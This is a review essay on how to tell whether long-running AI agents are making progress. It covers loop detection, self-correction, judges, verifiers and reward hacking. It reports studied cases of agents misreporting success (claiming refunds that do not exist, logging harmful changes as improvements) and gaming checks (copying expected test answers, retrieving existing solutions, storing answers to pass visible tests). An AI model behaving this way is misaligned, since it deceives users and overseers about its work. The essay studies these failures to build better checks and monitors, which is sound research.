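Showing that an agent is stuck is easier than showing that it is advancing. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one exactly and returns the same result. One agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found as visited, so each search returned the same coordinates.

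Loops become more common when an agent summarises its history to save space. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its attempts on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. This rose to 57.3% when it summarised its history each time the history passed 4,096 tokens. Chen and colleagues tested the role of memory by removing the record of the latest call from 300 such histories. The agent immediately repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record in place and 48.8% of the time without it.

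A better record doesn't fully solve the problem. In a quarter of its attempts, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. Even when a program blocked repeated calls, the agent still tried to make one in 71.3% of tasks.

Across six models, 59.5% of attempts with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of attempts without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the failure rates were 48% and 12%. A loop is therefore a useful warning, but some of the difference must come from harder tasks, which cause both more loops and more failures.

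Chen and colleagues trained the agent on its own loops. A program finds a repeated action and pairs it with the agent's next action that isn't a repeat. Training then makes the second action more likely and the repeated one less likely in the situation where the loop occurred. Nobody has to judge whether the attempt succeeded or supply a correct answer, but the preferred action, though new, may not be good.

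| Model | Attempts with a loop, before and after | Success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |

A 14B model's success rate also rose, from 45.1% to 52.3%, so loops seem to have contributed to the larger models' failures. For the 8B model, loops look more like a symptom of failure than a cause. Its average attempt shrank from 15 steps to fewer than five, which saved computation, but about three quarters of its attempts still failed.

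Both actions in the pair matter. Training the 8B model only to imitate the new actions left loops in 37.7% of its attempts. Penalizing each repeat during GRPO lowered the figure to 15.0%, which makes it a simpler but less effective method than training on both actions.

An agent can also loop less without succeeding more often, for example by trying a different useless action each time. A version of the 8B model trained on examples from several environments looped much less on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, but its success rate fell from 7.0% to 5.8%. In ScienceWorld, which simulates experiments, its success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

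The method needs no labels, but it isn't purely intrinsic, because the program compares results supplied by the environment. This makes the sign hard to dispute, though it can still give a false alarm when repetition is sensible. For example, an agent that checks whether a long computation has finished may get the answer "running" five times without being stuck. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, reports an agent as stuck only after the same action has returned the same result four times in a row.

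### Comparing signals before training

Belief rewards, hindsight reviews and other step signals each come with their own training recipe. When one recipe produces a better agent than another, the cause may be the signal, or it may be the weights, the examples or the length of training. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues designed QVal to test the signals without training anything. Five of QVal's six authors also worked on the belief reward.

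QVal gives each signal a set of possible actions and checks whether it ranks them in the same order as a strong reference model's Q-values. Suppose the reference model would go on to succeed 60% of the time after action A, 35% after B and 10% after C. A signal that scores them 9, 4 and 1 has the right order, and its scale doesn't matter. Scores of 0.36, 0.61 and 0.10 look more like probabilities of success, but they wrongly put B first.

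The study tests 21 methods from seven families on six open models in four environments, with more than 1,200 evaluations. Some methods measure a model's confidence. Others use self-distillation, which compares the model with a better-informed copy of itself, or embedding similarities, which compare numerical representations of texts or images. The simple baselines prompt a model for a judgement.

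These simple prompts consistently beat the recent specialised methods. Methods from the same family also tended to perform alike, which suggests that the source of a signal matters more than each paper's refinements. Both findings held across model sizes, environments and kinds of observation. *SignalBench* presents the same study under another name, with the same 21 methods, so its matching conclusion isn't independent confirmation.

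This does not necessarily contradict Ma and colleagues' finding that prompting for progress made agents worse, because the two experiments used progress estimates differently. In QVal, the score only has to rank the available actions. In the WebShop pilot, the agent estimated how much of the task it had completed, then acted with that estimate in its prompt. A wrong statement in the prompt, such as "the colour is already selected", can lead the agent to choose a bad action even if the same model would rank the available actions well. It is therefore safer to have the model compare candidate actions and let the system pick one than to feed a completion percentage back to the agent.

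Agreement with a strong model's Q-values is good evidence that a signal contains information about which action to take, and measuring it takes far less computation than training an agent for every signal. But the result depends on the reference model. An ambitious step may be best for a strong model and hopeless for a weak one that can't follow it up. A reference model that can't exploit an unusual idea will also give it a low Q-value, so a signal that correctly rated the idea highly would score worse on the test.

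The test also needs tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the reference model. If the model can recover from almost any mistake, every action leads to success about equally often. If it never succeeds, as on most open conjectures, every Q-value is zero. In both cases, the Q-values provide hardly any ranking of actions to match.

QVal also tests a signal on actions that were not chosen to raise its score, whereas an agent in training learns to choose actions that do. A signal that ranks ordinary actions well could therefore still fail in training, as the confidence rewards did. QVal is still useful for deciding which signals are worth the computation needed to try them in training.

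### Self-distillation against plain GRPO

Self-distillation is especially popular among researchers. A copy of the model, called the teacher, gets extra information during training, such as a summary of useful skills. The model being trained, called the student, works without it. The teacher then computes its own probability for each token the student wrote.

Suppose an agent is looking for a mug. The student gives "open the fridge" a probability of 20%, while the teacher, which has a hint that the mug is there, gives it 80%. The action is four times as likely with the hint, so a method can give it extra credit. Some methods instead train the student to imitate the teacher's probabilities, and one adds teacher continuations that the environment has confirmed as successful. With any of these methods, the student may learn to look in fridges even when nothing suggests the mug is there, because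 opening the fridge makes sense only with the hint.

In *More Methods, Better Agents?*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that new papers on the subject were appearing about once every two days. They compared ten of the methods with ordinary GRPO, using three sizes of Qwen3.5 and four tasks: household chores, simulated science, online shopping and questions that require searching. The 132 training runs took more than 12,000 GPU-hours.

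| Method | Average score over 12 settings | Settings in which it beat GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.7 | – |
| PCSD | 54.3 | 6 |
| ICSD | 44.8 | 7 |
| GRPO+OPSD | 43.1 | 6 |

Of the ten methods, only PCSD and AgentOPSD had a higher average than GRPO, and AgentOPSD's lead was 1.7 points. The other eight had lower averages, although every method beat GRPO in at least one setting. ICSD beat GRPO in most settings but still had a lower average, partly because one of its shopping agents finished with a success rate of zero. Testing only two or three settings could easily have made any of the ten look like an improvement.

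GRPO+OPSD was the best method for online shopping at all three sizes, but that doesn't show that the teacher helped. In the version that Zhong and colleagues used, the teacher's scores have no effect on the gradient of the added training term, so the method's success must come from something other than the teacher's judgement of the steps. The gains from coin-flip rewards likewise couldn't have come from information in the rewards.

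Scores in some runs also swung widely during training, which the final results don't show. On household chores, AgentOPSD's 4B model reached 60% success after 35 training steps, dropped to 4.3% or less between steps 45 and 70, and finished at 79.3%. If training had stopped at step 60, the method would have looked like a failure. Nine of the 132 runs ended at least 20 points below their best result.

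The extra computation often didn't improve the final score. In 112 of the 120 comparisons with GRPO, the other method took longer, and in more than half of those it also scored lower. AgentOPSD averaged 68.1% on household chores after its full training, compared with GRPO's 58.1%, but it had reached only 37.6% in the time GRPO needed.

Zhong and colleagues tested each finished model eight times, which shows how much its results vary between tests. However, they trained each method only once per setting, so the study can't show how much results vary between training runs. AgentOPSD's small average lead may be luck. PCSD's lead of 4.6 points looks more promising, but PCSD did worse than GRPO in five settings and took about 17% more training time. For now, plain GRPO is the sensible default, and anyone who adds self-distillation should compare it with plain GRPO on their own task.

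### Which signals remain on an unsolved problem

A signal that measures progress at each step in training can depend on information the system won't have when it works on a new problem. The table shows training and new problems separately.

| Signal | Outside information used | Available on an unsolved problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Change of belief | The true answer | No |
| Hindsight review | The final outcome | No, only the running estimate |
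| Self-distillation | Extra information for the teacher | No, unless someone has a useful hint |
| Progress advantage | Rewards from earlier training | Yes |
| Prompted comparison of actions | None beyond the model's training | Yes |
| Repeated actions | The tools' results | Yes |

A system searching for a proof should run the repeated-action test all the time because it takes almost no compute. If the system tries the same tactic on the same Lean goal and gets the same error, it should do something else. Prompted comparisons can help it choose what to try next. Neither method can estimate, as in the olympiad example, the chance at noon that the draft will become a proof by evening.

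Even the test for being stuck is weaker in mathematics than in a simulated shop. Claude's list of ideas included restatements of the Riemann hypothesis, which an exact comparison would have missed because they used different words. Recognising that two differently worded ideas are the same can require a proof.

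## What happens when an agent decides for itself that it is advancing?

A program can detect when an agent repeats itself, but not when it keeps making new changes that don't help. Detecting that requires judging whether each change helped, and in many systems the agent makes this judgment itself.

### Early tests of self-correction

In 2023, a popular way to improve a language model's answer was to have the model criticise it and try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 on grade-school maths problems. The model's first answers were right 95.5% of the time, but this fell to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. The score rose to 97.5% when the researchers' program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the process as soon as the model got it right. Some earlier papers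 that reported gains from self-correction had used correct answers in this way.

Looking up the answers kept the model from changing answers that were already right. Without that lookup, the older GPT-3.5 turned right answers into wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. The wording of the request also mattered. The accuracy of Llama 2, an open model, fell from 62% to 43.5% when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58% when it was asked to verify its answer and explain.

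Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared self-checking with checking by a program that makes no mistakes. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds and allowed up to 15 tries.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | A program checks and explains the first error | A program checks, with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
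| Make 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Colour a network so that linked points differ | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Plan how to stack blocks | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| The same planning task in disguised wording | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-4 did so badly at colouring because it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. The system kept discarding right answers and ended with worse ones. Self-checking helped on the ordinary block-stacking task, where GPT-4 wrongly rejected only 15% of correct plans. In the last column, GPT-4 simply answered the same question again until the program accepted an answer. That preserved most of the gain on three of the four tasks, so a reliable check and several guesses mattered more than the criticism.

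These results are from 2023 models. Developers have since trained models to check their own work, as DeepSeek did when its proof generator kept overrating its proofs. Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher on olympiad problems when it checked its drafts repeatedly. Anthropic reports a similar change in coding. With Claude Opus 4.5, a separate evaluator caught meaningful problems throughout a build. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary for tasks the model already did reliably, but it still helped with tasks at the limit of the model's abilities. Self-criticism therefore no longer generally makes answers worse, but it helps only as far as the model can tell good work from bad, which is hardest on tasks that take days.

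### Fifty-four claimed improvements

In many long tasks, success depends on how the world responds. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, built a small example where an AI agent edits a website's sign-up pages to get as many sign-ups as possible. A simulator reads four features of the pages: whether they have a clear sign-up button, how large the page is, how many steps sign-up takes and how long the text is. From these it calculates how many of a fixed group of simulated visitors sign up. The agent has no network connection to the simulator, and the researchers tested this barrier before every run.

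Each run has six cycles. In each, the agent proposes a change and a judge accepts or rejects it. Accepted changes go live, and the system undoes rejected ones. The agent, its tools and the task stay the same, and only the judge and its feedback differ:

- **The agent's own word.** If the agent edits the files and explains why the change should help, the system accepts it.
- **A stronger language model.** This judge reads the complete files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions tell it to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that make the page heavier.
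- **The simulator.** The system accepts a change only if the number of sign-ups rises.

Park and Choi ran each version three times, for 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but the simulator showed none for 30 of the 54 changes (56%). The pages started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups, and the last two columns of the table are also averages over three runs.

| Judge | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Highest sign-ups reached | Sign-ups at the end |
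|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own word | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger language model | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The simulator's rule guarantees its zero, so the other two rows are more informative. The judges in those rows accepted 14 bad changes, all of which lowered the number of sign-ups.

In one run, the agent judged its own changes. It first cut two steps, rewrote the landing page with a clear button and removed a verification step, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added praise from users, an email box and a customer's quotation, and sign-ups fell to 91, but it recorded all six changes as improvements. Its judgement looked good at first because the obvious changes were also effective. Once it had made those, the remaining changes seemed plausible but reduced sign-ups.

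The stronger model accepted four of the ten harmful changes it saw and rejected three of the eight helpful ones. It accepted helpful changes at a higher rate than harmful ones, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. In one cycle it approved a redesigned top section with a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. The judge could work out the page's size from the files, but it had no information about how much size mattered to these visitors.

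The simulator had an extra advantage because its feedback included how many sign-ups each change had gained or lost. Park and Choi therefore ran another version in which the agent learned only whether the simulator had accepted the change. The final average was 110.0 sign-ups, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping good changes and undoing bad ones.

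### When the files contain the evidence

Park and Choi also gave the agent a task whose success anyone could check by reading the files. The pages had to contain a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model now accepted every change that met more of the requirements and rejected the rest, including the polishing the agent kept doing after it had met all five. In an earlier trial, where the judge received only part of the input, 17% of the changes it accepted had brought no improvement.

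The agent's claims of progress were still unreliable. Half of the changes accepted on the basis of those claims added nothing, even though the agent had the same list of requirements.

Park and Choi conclude that where the evidence is found matters more than how good the judge is. A good model can tell whether a change worked by reading the files if the evidence is there, but a better model won't help much if the evidence is only in the visitors' behaviour.

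This was a pilot with one agent, one strong judge and three short runs per version, so the percentages are rough. The researchers also chose the simulator's four features and their weights, which determined how often a plausible change would fail, so the same judge might have looked much better or much worse with other weights. The direction of the result is still believable, because companies that test changes to real websites often find that ideas their experts liked make no difference or do harm.

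Park and Choi also revised the definition of an error. Their original plan counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition none of the three judges made any errors. The new definition also counts accepted changes that were harmful, and they reported results under both. The new definition is more sensible, but the revision is another reason to treat the experiment as exploratory.

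Results from a real website also take time to collect and contain random noise, unlike the simulator's. Suppose a change raises the true sign-up rate from 10% to 11%, and the system shows each version of the page to 1,000 people. About a quarter of the time, the new page will not get more sign-ups than the old one. A rule that accepts any increase would therefore reject some good changes and accept some bad ones, so a real system needs more visitors or a stricter statistical test.

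The number of sign-ups is also an imperfect measure of what a site's owner wants. The stronger model rejected one proposal to remove email verification because it would mostly add unverified accounts. The simulator counted seven more sign-ups, so the study records the rejection as a mistake, though many owners would probably agree with the model's decision.

The idea for the experiment came from a real web service that an agent had run for about six weeks. The system accepted a cycle's work if the agent produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. When the developers made acceptance depend on real results, the agent switched from analysis to releasing changes in its next cycles. This is only one uncontrolled case, but it shows how an agent can recognise that it is stuck and still get credit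 for analysing why.

### Reporting success after a failure

The same problem is easier to measure on tasks with a definite end. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 attempts by eight AI models at simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program checked each attempt by comparing the company's final records with the correct ones. Of the 1,730 attempts that failed, 616 (36%) ended in what Advani calls false success, where the agent claims to have succeeded, for instance by announcing a refund that isn't in the database.

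The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Because most attempts succeeded, claims of success were still fairly reliable. About 93% of them were true, assuming every real success also ended with such a claim. The same tendency to claim success after failing would be much more misleading on harder work. If an agent succeeds at one task in ten and claims success in 36% of its failures, fewer than a quarter of its claims are true.

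These claims often rest on evidence that is real but doesn't show what the agent claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the request it was meant to update hadn't changed. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project for testing agents, has a separate label for cases where the agent's own improvised check passes but the official one fails.

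False success made up 3% of failures in the telecom tasks and nearly half in the other two settings. In telecom, the simulated customer could also check the system's state. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the facts, but Advani had only one such setting and 15 cases, and the tasks differed in other ways.

### Five judges that read the transcript

Advani then asked five language models to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Each judge was scored on the chance that it would find a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the transcript without the agent's closing message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. Advani concludes that judges fail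 to use the information they have.

The test was harder for any judge that gave weight to confident language, because Advani identified false successes by their confident closing words but included real successes whatever their wording. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score from 0.58 to 0.64, which suggests that the wording had misled it, but Sonnet was still far from reliable.

A second test, on agents that operate simulated personal apps, supports the conclusion much less than Advani suggests. The best judge scored 0.54, but all 200 attempts had failed, with the agent claiming success in half of them and admitting failure in the other half. A perfect judge would answer "not completed" every time and would score 0.5 if it was equally sure of each answer. The judges also saw only the names of the operations each agent had called, without the results.

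A simple statistical program did better than the judges on the customer-service attempts, scoring 0.83. It learned from labelled examples which words and pairs of words tend to appear in false successes. When the program and the best judge each flagged the most suspicious 10% of attempts, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the judge 13%. However, half of the program's flags were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse. In a familiar setting, the program is useful for choosing which attempts a person should review, but it can't confirm that, for example, a refund exists.

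### Recognising a cheat in the code

Language models have done much better at spotting cheating in short programs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them, so an agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program. A judge read only the problem and the final code.

On problems with clear rules and correct tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating. But the researchers had only 12 confirmed cases, and their published rates imply that only about four were on these problems. They also didn't review every program that the judges had passed, so they could have missed some cases.

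Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with a faulty test. The agent had written code to satisfy that test, but the judge hadn't seen the tests, so the code may have looked like an honest mistake. This fits Park and Choi's explanation well, since the judge failed where part of the evidence was missing.

Detecting cheating is also a narrower task than measuring progress. On the clear problems, 35% of Claude Code's programs were honest attempts that gave wrong answers. A judge would be correct to clear them of cheating, but the agent still wouldn't know from that whether it was closer to a solution. Gabor and colleagues add that other researchers have had less success with such judges on larger collections of code.

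### Does the location of the evidence explain the results?

Park and Choi see no conflict between their result and *EvilGenie*, because a cheat is visible in the code, unlike a future sign-up. They also count Advani's study as support, but it fits their explanation less well.

| Task | What the judge read | Did it contain the evidence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising sign-ups (Park and Choi) | Files, changes and past verdicts | No | 4 of 9 accepted changes did harm |
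| Meeting five requirements (Park and Choi) | The same | Yes | No errors |
| Finding cheats on clear problems (Gabor and colleagues) | Problem and final code | Yes | 1 false alarm, no known misses |
| Finding false successes (Advani) | Conversation, tool results and task specification | For the most part | 0.63, where 0.5 is chance |

In the last row, the judge did not judge well even though it had a list of the expected actions and a record of what the agent had done. Access to the facts therefore looks necessary but not sufficient.

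One likely reason is that some answers take the judge more work to find. Counting five requirements on a short page is easy. In a customer-service transcript, the judge has to follow a long conversation, match each promise with a tool call and notice when a call is missing or has the wrong details. The judges also differed. Advani's included GPT-4o and other models already old in 2026, and newer ones might do better. Nobody has given the same judge all four tasks, so we can't use these studies to separate the effect of the evidence from that of the judge's skill.

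An agent's designer should therefore give the judge access to the facts and a specific question it can answer from them. "Does the database contain a refund of $686 for this customer?" is a much better question than "Did the agent complete the task?", and an ordinary program can check for the refund.

### Designs for long runs

*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's advice on the software that surrounds an agent, describes a simple routine for long-running coding agents. In the first session, the agent writes a list of required features, with steps for testing each one. In later sessions, it chooses one feature at a time and marks it as passing only after using the program as a person would. According to a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), the Anthropic team stores the list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite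 it.

This reduces the risk that an agent declares a half-finished program complete. But if the agent sets the flags itself, the list still depends on the agent's own reports. Bernstein, a tool for running coding agents, reruns each feature's check and sets the flag from the result. It also stores a digital fingerprint of the list to detect edits, and by default it does not mark the job complete while any feature fails.

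For bug fixes, Anthropic recommends writing a test first and confirming that it fails for the expected reason. The agent must then make the test pass without being able to edit it. If the test passes after the change, that is good evidence that the change fixed that case, though the bug may still appear in others.

A pass count can mislead when one failure matters more than all the passes. In AlphaProof Nexus's "3/4 proved", the unproved fourth goal was the open problem itself. Similarly, a program might pass 199 of the 200 features on a list and still be useless because of the one that fails.

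Long runs also need a reliable memory, because an agent may work through many sessions and start each one with only a summary of the last. Park and Choi recommend append-only logs, where the agent can add entries but can't change old ones. If the log shows zero sign-ups on Monday, the agent can't rewrite that entry in a later session to make its progress look better. They also have the judge write each rejection to a file that the agent must read at the start of the next session. Both ideas are reasonable, but the sign-up experiment didn't test either one separately.

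The most expensive part of these designs is a separate evaluator that can examine the work directly. In Anthropic's system, one agent plans an application, another builds it and a third evaluates it. The builder and the evaluator agree on what "done" means before coding starts. For one stage of a game-making program, this definition had 27 criteria. The evaluator later clicks through the running program and checks its database.

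The evaluator was too lenient at first, even though it was separate from the builder. Early versions found real problems, judged them unimportant and approved the work. The developer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised its instructions over several rounds. Anthropic found that making a separate evaluator strict was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

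For the game-making program, a single agent produced something that looked finished, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison, and the planner had also given the builder a much more detailed brief, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the evaluator.

An agent also has to recognise when to stop. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as it approached its context limit, and that the developers responded by restarting it with a clean context. Other agents carry on after they have succeeded. *Done, But Not Sure*, a 2026 study of agents in simulated environments, reports that InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but never reported success in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. Claude's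 early doubts about its work on the zeta function were a more serious misjudgement, since they could have ended a search that later found a new theorem. An outside check can correct the first two errors by testing whether the agent has reached the goal, but it can't correct the third because an ongoing search has no finished result to check.

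## How do outside checks fail when a system is optimised against them?

An outside check stops an agent from approving its own work, but training and search both favour whatever passes the check, even if it isn't what people wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that optimisation widens the gap between any check and what people intended. A contrasting view is that an external verifier stays equally reliable as models improve, because a compiler or proof checker applies the same rules to every model.

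### The rule and the goal

Both claims can be true. A check can be reliable, in that it applies its rule correctly, and the gap can still widen if the rule doesn't fully capture the goal.

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the check is a set of twenty lists. A program that only stores the twenty sorted lists will pass, even if the test runner works correctly. Early in training, perhaps 30% of attempts sort the lists and 1% store the answers, so about 97% of passes are genuine. If training changes those shares to 40% each, only half the passes are genuine, so a pass is much weaker evidence that a program can sort, even though the tests haven't changed.

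Checks can also apply their own rule incorrectly, as Lean's kernel did when it accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. *Veritas* (2026), which has a coding agent write verifiers for other agents' tasks, lists the ways a verifier can fail, which are rejecting correct work, accepting wrong work, or never being delivered. These are ordinary bugs that people can fix. A gap between the rule and the goal is harder to fix, because people often can't specify everything they want until they see a result that lacks it.

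Reward hacking is not inevitable when a rule can state the goal exactly, though the Qwen Team calls it an inevitable result of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. For example, once experts had vetted a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, more optimisation could not get a proof of something else accepted unless the proof checker's kernel had a bug. Few software projects have a specification that precise.

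### Three qualities of a check

The Qwen Team judges checks by three qualities. Scalability means that the check is cheap enough to run throughout training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent it reflects. Robustness is whether its verdicts hold up on unusual work and against a model that is learning to pass. The paper's view of the common checks is roughly this:

| Check | Scalable? | Faithful? | Robust? |
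|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only to a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| LLM judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The team then built four kinds of verifier for its Qwen models, and the results show that the table makes unit tests look somewhat better than they are.

### Tests for bug fixes

The first verifier uses real changes to public software. A program separates the fix in each change from its tests, then confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. This shows that the tests detect the bug, but not that they match the written task. Some tasks were only a few words long or referred to private conversations, and some tests expected a misspelling in the output.

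An AI judge that explored each task found unclear instructions fairly reliably, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 91–95% against human labels. It was less reliable at judging whether the tests matched the instructions, scoring 75–81%. Tasks that no attempt had solved were much more often faulty, so when an agent never passes, the cause may be a broken check rather than a hard problem.

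Agents also took shortcuts by retrieving existing solutions. In a review of one model's training attempts, the agent did this in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Part of the difference may be because easier tasks have solutions that are easier to find, but training would still tend to reinforce the behaviour.

A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a behaviour spreads under GRPO. If it occurs in a share π of rollouts and has an average advantage Ā, its log-weight, which determines how often the model produces it, changes in each batch by

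Δθ = κη × π × Ā,

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour in 4% of rollouts therefore gains a tenth as much as one in 40% with the same average advantage. A shortcut can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. This would fit the Qwen Team's training run without a monitor, in which honest performance fell sharply only at a late stage.

To fix this, the team added a monitor that examines the agent's commands, network access and edits, and penalises suspicious shortcuts. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looks for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three collections of bug-fixing tasks, and its last row is the sum of the other two rows.

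| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone who looked only at the test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. However, the same monitor supplied the penalty and counted the shortcuts afterwards, so any shortcut it couldn't recognise would appear in the first row as honest work.

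### Checklists for web pages

A web page can run without errors and still look terrible or have buttons that do nothing. For web page tasks, the Qwen Team had a language model score code and screenshots against a checklist averaging 26 items per task. Across 671 tasks, the judge ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But its verdicts matched people's on only 34–41% of 15,698 individual comparisons, which is low even if a tie counts as a third possible result. Training rewards individual attempts, so a judge that ranks models well can still give poor rewards.

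When the team used judges of this kind in training, models learned to write longer and longer code because length raised their scores. The replacement judge operates the page. A planner writes a list of clicks and other actions, a browser carries them out, and a model scores recordings of the result together with the code. With this judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team also trained a model on drafts that the judge had selected as the best of four, which raised the model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

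To save computation, the planner writes the whole list before the first click, so unlike a human tester, it can't investigate something unexpected that appears halfway through.

### Users as verifiers

The Qwen Team regards users as the most faithful verifiers, since the intent is theirs. It collected conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neutral. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% were rejections and only 3.5% were approvals, since satisfied users mostly just ask for the next thing.

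The team trained a model to move towards responses that users approved and away from those they rejected. The model solved 28.1% of an internal set of software tasks, compared with 14.8% after ordinary training on the same conversations. Simply leaving out the rejected responses lowered the average score on three public benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Rejected responses often contain a lot of sound work along with the mistake, so discarding them loses useful examples.

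Users can only object to what they notice. If the assistant introduces a bug that appears a month later, the user's next message will probably be neutral. Showing users tests doesn't necessarily help, because they then have to check whether the tests capture what they meant, as *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out.

### An agent that evaluates whole programs

For long tasks, such as building a complete program from a description, the Qwen Team used another agent as the verifier. The verifier turns the description into a checklist, examines the code, and gives a pass rate and an overall score. The team compared the verifier's scores with results from the original programs' test suites on 104 tasks, with up to four candidate programs for each.

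Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it, or tested single functions in a program that couldn't start. Some repaired the program before grading it, and others excused failed tests. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best candidate on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%. Even more detailed instructions lowered this to 59.6%, apparently because the model couldn't follow so many rules at once.

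The improvement was smaller than it looks. The average loss from picking a candidate other than the best barely changed on the test suites, going from 8.6 to 8.9 percentage points. The evaluator made fewer wrong choices, but each lost more on average. Training data that it had selected still gave better results than a random selection of the same size. The evaluator was built because fixed tests can't cover such programs, so the test suites are also an incomplete standard.

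### Visible and hidden tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far passing the visible tests overstates the quality of a program. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would, but required nothing beyond the written specification. Their measure was the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

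Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, whatever its score on the hidden ones. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join tables, group rows and filter groups in separate queries, but failed when a single query needed all three.

The gap grew with the length of the task, measured in lines of a reference solution. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in length. The worst-case gap was 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks over 25,000 lines. Length predicts the gap only roughly, with an R² of 0.21, because some long programs divide neatly into parts and some short ones don't.

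Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is misleading because they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that didn't work together. An agent that honestly tried to build a large system but lacked the skill would leave the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that lack of skill accounts for much of it. Whatever the cause, the practical problem is the same for someone relying on the visible tests.

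Search can make this problem worse. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a program that only reproduced stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the second program because its visible score was higher, so measured progress rose even though the genuine compiler was lost.

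Attempts to cheat on long tasks don't always succeed. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), another collection of very long software tasks, reports attempts to cheat on 15 of the 20 tasks it audited, but none earned a reward. The attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so agents still have an incentive to cheat if a check has a weakness.

### Checking the evidence before grading

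Some checks fail because the judge accepts the agent's report as true. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called Sauron that checks each claim against its source before using it in a verdict. Sauron can consult the final state, such as saved files and database entries, and the trace, a record of what the agent did and what its tools returned.

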